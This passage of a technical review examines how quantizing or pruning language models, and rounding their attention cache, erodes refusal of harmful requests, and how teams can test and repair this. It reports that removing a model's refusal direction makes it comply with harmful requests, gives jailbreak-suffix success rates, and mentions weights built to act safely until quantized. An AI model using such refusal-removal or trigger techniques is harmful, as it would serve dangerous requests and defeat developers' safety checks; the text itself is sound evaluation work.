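The mix of positive and negative correlations is weaker evidence than it sounds that the relationship between quality and safety differs between models. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six would have the same sign only 2 times in 64. Chance alone would then produce mixed signs in about 35 of the 36 pairings. Whether quality and refusal are unrelated or their relationship differs between models, a team cannot use quality to predict refusal.

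### Signals inside the model

Checking a model's internal activations might predict safety behaviour better than checking its ordinary replies. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compares the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after compression. This direction is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones.

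A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Quantization barely changed the direction, which kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original model's. Pruning half of the weights changed it much more, lowering the similarity to between 0.34 and 0.90.

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the stable direction explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. Among their pruned models, however, similarity did not predict safety well.

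| Pruned model | Method and range-setting data | Similarity to original direction | Attack success with suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | By size, no data | 0.34 | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refused harmful requests | 0.35 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refused harmful requests | 0.73 | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 13% |

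The original models' attack success rates were 9% for Llama-2 and 1% for Llama-3. For both models, the Wanda build whose direction was more similar to the original's was easier to attack. The sample data seem to have mattered more, because the builds resisted attacks better when Wanda chose weights using harmful requests and refusals. Each rate comes from only 100 prompts, scored by phrase matching, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

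Chhabra and Khalili also repaired the pruned models by strengthening the original direction r in one layer's weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^{\mathsf T} W.$$

With α at 0.01 or 0.02, this cut the success rate of attacks on one Llama-2 build from 24% to about 14% and barely changed the model's scores on five ordinary tasks.

Kadadekar's results show that a stable direction does not guarantee refusal. Cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those whose refusal rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. Cosine similarity measures only how closely two directions align, not how far a harmful prompt moves the activations along the direction or how later layers process them.

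Kadadekar's other internal measures did no better. Neither changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token nor changes in calibration separated dangerous builds from the rest. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this ratio was about the same in safe and dangerous builds.

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) converted a model's internal state just before it replies into the words it is closest to producing, then counted the words related to danger and refusal. Their score is the probability that a dangerous prompt yields more of these words than a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous. They tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

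Rounding to 8 bits changed the score by at most 0.011. At 4 bits it fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, but the share of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. Two larger Qwen3 models did worse at 4 bits on a combined score that also counts words of compliance, but neither gave more harmful replies. The internal changes did not predict behaviour on the prompts in the study, though they might be early signs of weakness that a harder attack would expose. Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing their test does not certify a model as safe.

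### A screen based on refusal wording

Kadadekar had more success with a check on how models word their refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index measures four changes between an original and its build:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the share of openings that are unique
- how evenly refusals are spread across different openings
- the average length of a refusal.

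The index rescales the size of each change to a number φ between 0 and 1 and adds them with weights w:

$$\text{index} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\varphi_i.$$

The index gives more weight to features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 34 points, refusals became 68 tokens longer, and the build's index was 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.10, the screen flagged 22 of the 45 compressed builds for a full safety test, including all ten in the table of hidden dangers. The best single feature, the share of unique openings, flagged nine of those ten.

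Kadadekar chose the index's features, weights and cut-off using the same 45 builds on which it was tested. Recalculating the weights without each build in turn gave the same result, but the features and cut-off stayed fixed, so this was not an independent test. A much simpler rule does almost as well on these data. Flagging every AWQ or GPTQ build and every llama.cpp file of about 3 bits or fewer catches the same ten and flags 23 builds, one more than the index. That rule is also based on these results, but applying it requires only the file's name.

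The index also saves little testing, because it requires refusals from both models on harmful prompts. Anyone who has collected those replies can have a judge count the refusals directly.

### Perplexity and the attention cache

In their study of the attention cache, Xu and colleagues kept every model's weights at 16 bits and rounded only the stored intermediate results. They tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five test sets, which covered blunt harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous and ordinary instructions. Their main measure is the share of the original's refusals that turn into compliance:

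$$\text{refusals lost} = \frac{\text{prompts the original refuses and the build fulfils}}{\text{prompts the original refuses}}.$$

Perplexity did not reliably predict loss of refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, but a perplexity check would have missed this because perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's. Refusal also failed in Qwen-2.5-7B with a 6-bit cache, and there the check would have caught the problem, since perplexity was 1,803 times the original's. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals although its perplexity rose to 31.0. The check would have given a false alarm about refusal in that case, though a perplexity of 31 is reason enough to reject a build.

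The measure counts lost refusals but not gained ones, so random changes would still give a positive number. Nonsensical output may also count as compliance, which could inflate the 90.3% of refusals that Qwen lost with a 4-bit cache. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones that sounded dangerous. It refused 85.2% of the harmless requests, up from 2.0%, while 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe requests turned into compliance.

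The problem also appeared in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals when vLLM stored the cache in an 8-bit format called E5M2. It lost 7.1% with a related format, E4M3, and 0.2% with simulated rounding to evenly spaced 8-bit values. E5M2 uses five bits to cover a wide range of sizes and leaves only two for precision, while E4M3 leaves three. *Technical Report 145* (Kadadekar, 2026) found no loss of safety from E4M3 in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The two results are compatible, since the models differ and E4M3 is the milder format.

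Xu and colleagues trace the losses to shared scales. Each vector in the cache has many positions, called channels, and some vary much more than others. Suppose one channel spans 70 units and another, which carries information about refusal, spans 4. A 3-bit scale has eight values and therefore seven steps, so if both channels share a scale, each step is 10 units wide. Every value in the second channel may round to the same number. If the second channel had its own scale, each step would be about 0.57 units wide. But separate scales hardly help if the refusal information is in the widest channel.

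Perplexity can miss damage to refusal because it reflects every channel, while refusal may depend on only a few. Xu and colleagues estimate that the parts of the activations that carry refusal are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the activations as a whole, but their derivation gives this factor only if those parts also have far less energy than average.

Their diagnostic works in four steps:

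1. Round the cache of one layer at a time and count lost refusals on at least 50 harmful prompts, to find the most sensitive layer.
2. Count how many other layers are sensitive.
3. In the most sensitive layer, compare a shared scale with separate scales for each channel, using 20 prompts.
4. Choose a repair from the results of steps 2 and 3.

The third step produces a number called per-channel reduction:

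$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1-\frac{\text{refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{refusals lost with a shared scale}}.$$

If the value is high, finer scales should help, so the repair gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. If it is low, the repair keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The table shows the results on AdvBench.

| Model | Cache bits | PCR | Repair | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
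|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 54.5% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 100% | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 75.0% | Groups of 64 | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 87.5% | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 55.6% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 50.0% | Groups of 64 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
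| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 88.9% | Groups of 64 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 76.9% | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 70.0% | Groups of 64 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The repairs need no training and prevented 52% to 98% of the losses in the eight models with a real problem. Most models needed 3% to 7% more cache memory, but Phi-3.5-mini needed 47% more. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

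The table does not fully support Xu and colleagues' claim that the diagnostic predicted the right kind of repair for all nine models. Qwen, Phi and Yi have almost the same PCR but received three different repairs, so PCR alone does not determine the repair. The written rule for values between 30% and 70% combines 16-bit layers with groups of 64, which none of the three received. A better test used OLMo-2-7B, a model from a family not used to develop the method. The diagnostic recommended groups of 64, which recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals.

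Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that a model's later training, rather than its architecture, determines how widely the model spreads refusal across layers and channels. If so, engineers would have to repeat the diagnostic whenever a developer retrains the model.

The diagnostic predicts refusal better than perplexity does because it is itself a small refusal test. Its success shows that a refusal test can need few resources, but doesn't show that a team can skip the test.

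### How many prompts a test needs

A small refusal test can find a collapse like Qwen's but will often miss a modest shift. If a share c of labels changes between the original and the build, and the overall rate shifts by s, the number of paired prompts needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{c}+0.84\sqrt{c-s^2}\right)^2}{s^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a shift that is not there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Kaya's 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B changed about 18% of labels. With c = 0.18 and s = 0.05,

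$$n = \frac{(1.96\times 0.424+0.84\times 0.421)^2}{0.0025} \approx 560.$$

Detecting a 2-point shift would take about 3,500 prompts, and a test with 100 prompts could reliably detect only a shift of about 12 points. Pairing, which means giving both models the same prompts, greatly reduces the number needed. If the original and the build received different prompts, and each complied about 45% of the time, detecting a 5-point shift would take about 1,500 prompts per model.

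Rare failures, such as values outside a fitted range, need a different calculation. Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 inputs and none causes an overflow. If the true overflow rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%. A service with a million prompts a day could still have up to 300 overflows in that time.

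That limit applies only to inputs like those tested. Kern and colleagues' digit classifier overflowed on 5.18% of images from a second collection of handwritten digits. If the 10,000 inputs include only 100 jailbreaks, the test can only bound the overflow rate for jailbreaks at about 3%, regardless of the results on the other 9,900.

### What an adequate comparison contains

An adequate comparison tests the exact build that users will get, with the same software, chat format and cache precision. A safety test of the original cannot replace this, because quantization can introduce accidental errors. Kadadekar also cites research showing that someone can prepare weights that behave safely at full precision and harmfully once quantized. The original should run through the same software wherever possible, so that a difference in chat format is not mistaken for an effect of rounding.

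Both models should answer the same prompts at the same sampling temperature. Prasad and Pal note that safety evaluations usually treat temperature as an implementation detail. Some labels will change even without compression, and Khan and Tiwari point to Blagojevich and Sunderland's approach of counting only the changes beyond that baseline. An 8-bit build gives a second baseline by showing how many labels change when almost no quality is lost.

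The prompts should cover the languages users speak and include blunt harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and some requests that the original model only narrowly refuses. For each group it wants to report on, the team should base the number of prompts on the smallest shift it needs to detect.

One judge should label all the replies, with a separate label for nonsense. People should then check a sample that includes cases where the judge gave both models' replies the same label, because Kaya's human labels showed that a judge can miss many changes in those cases. The results should include lost and gained refusals separately, the net shift, and ordinary task scores.

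If the system acts on the model's confidence, the comparison should also include accuracy and average confidence, overall and on the answers that changed. If the approximation uses polynomial activations, lookup tables or fixed scales, the team should also check whether any of these prompts, including the long ones, produce values outside the fitted range.
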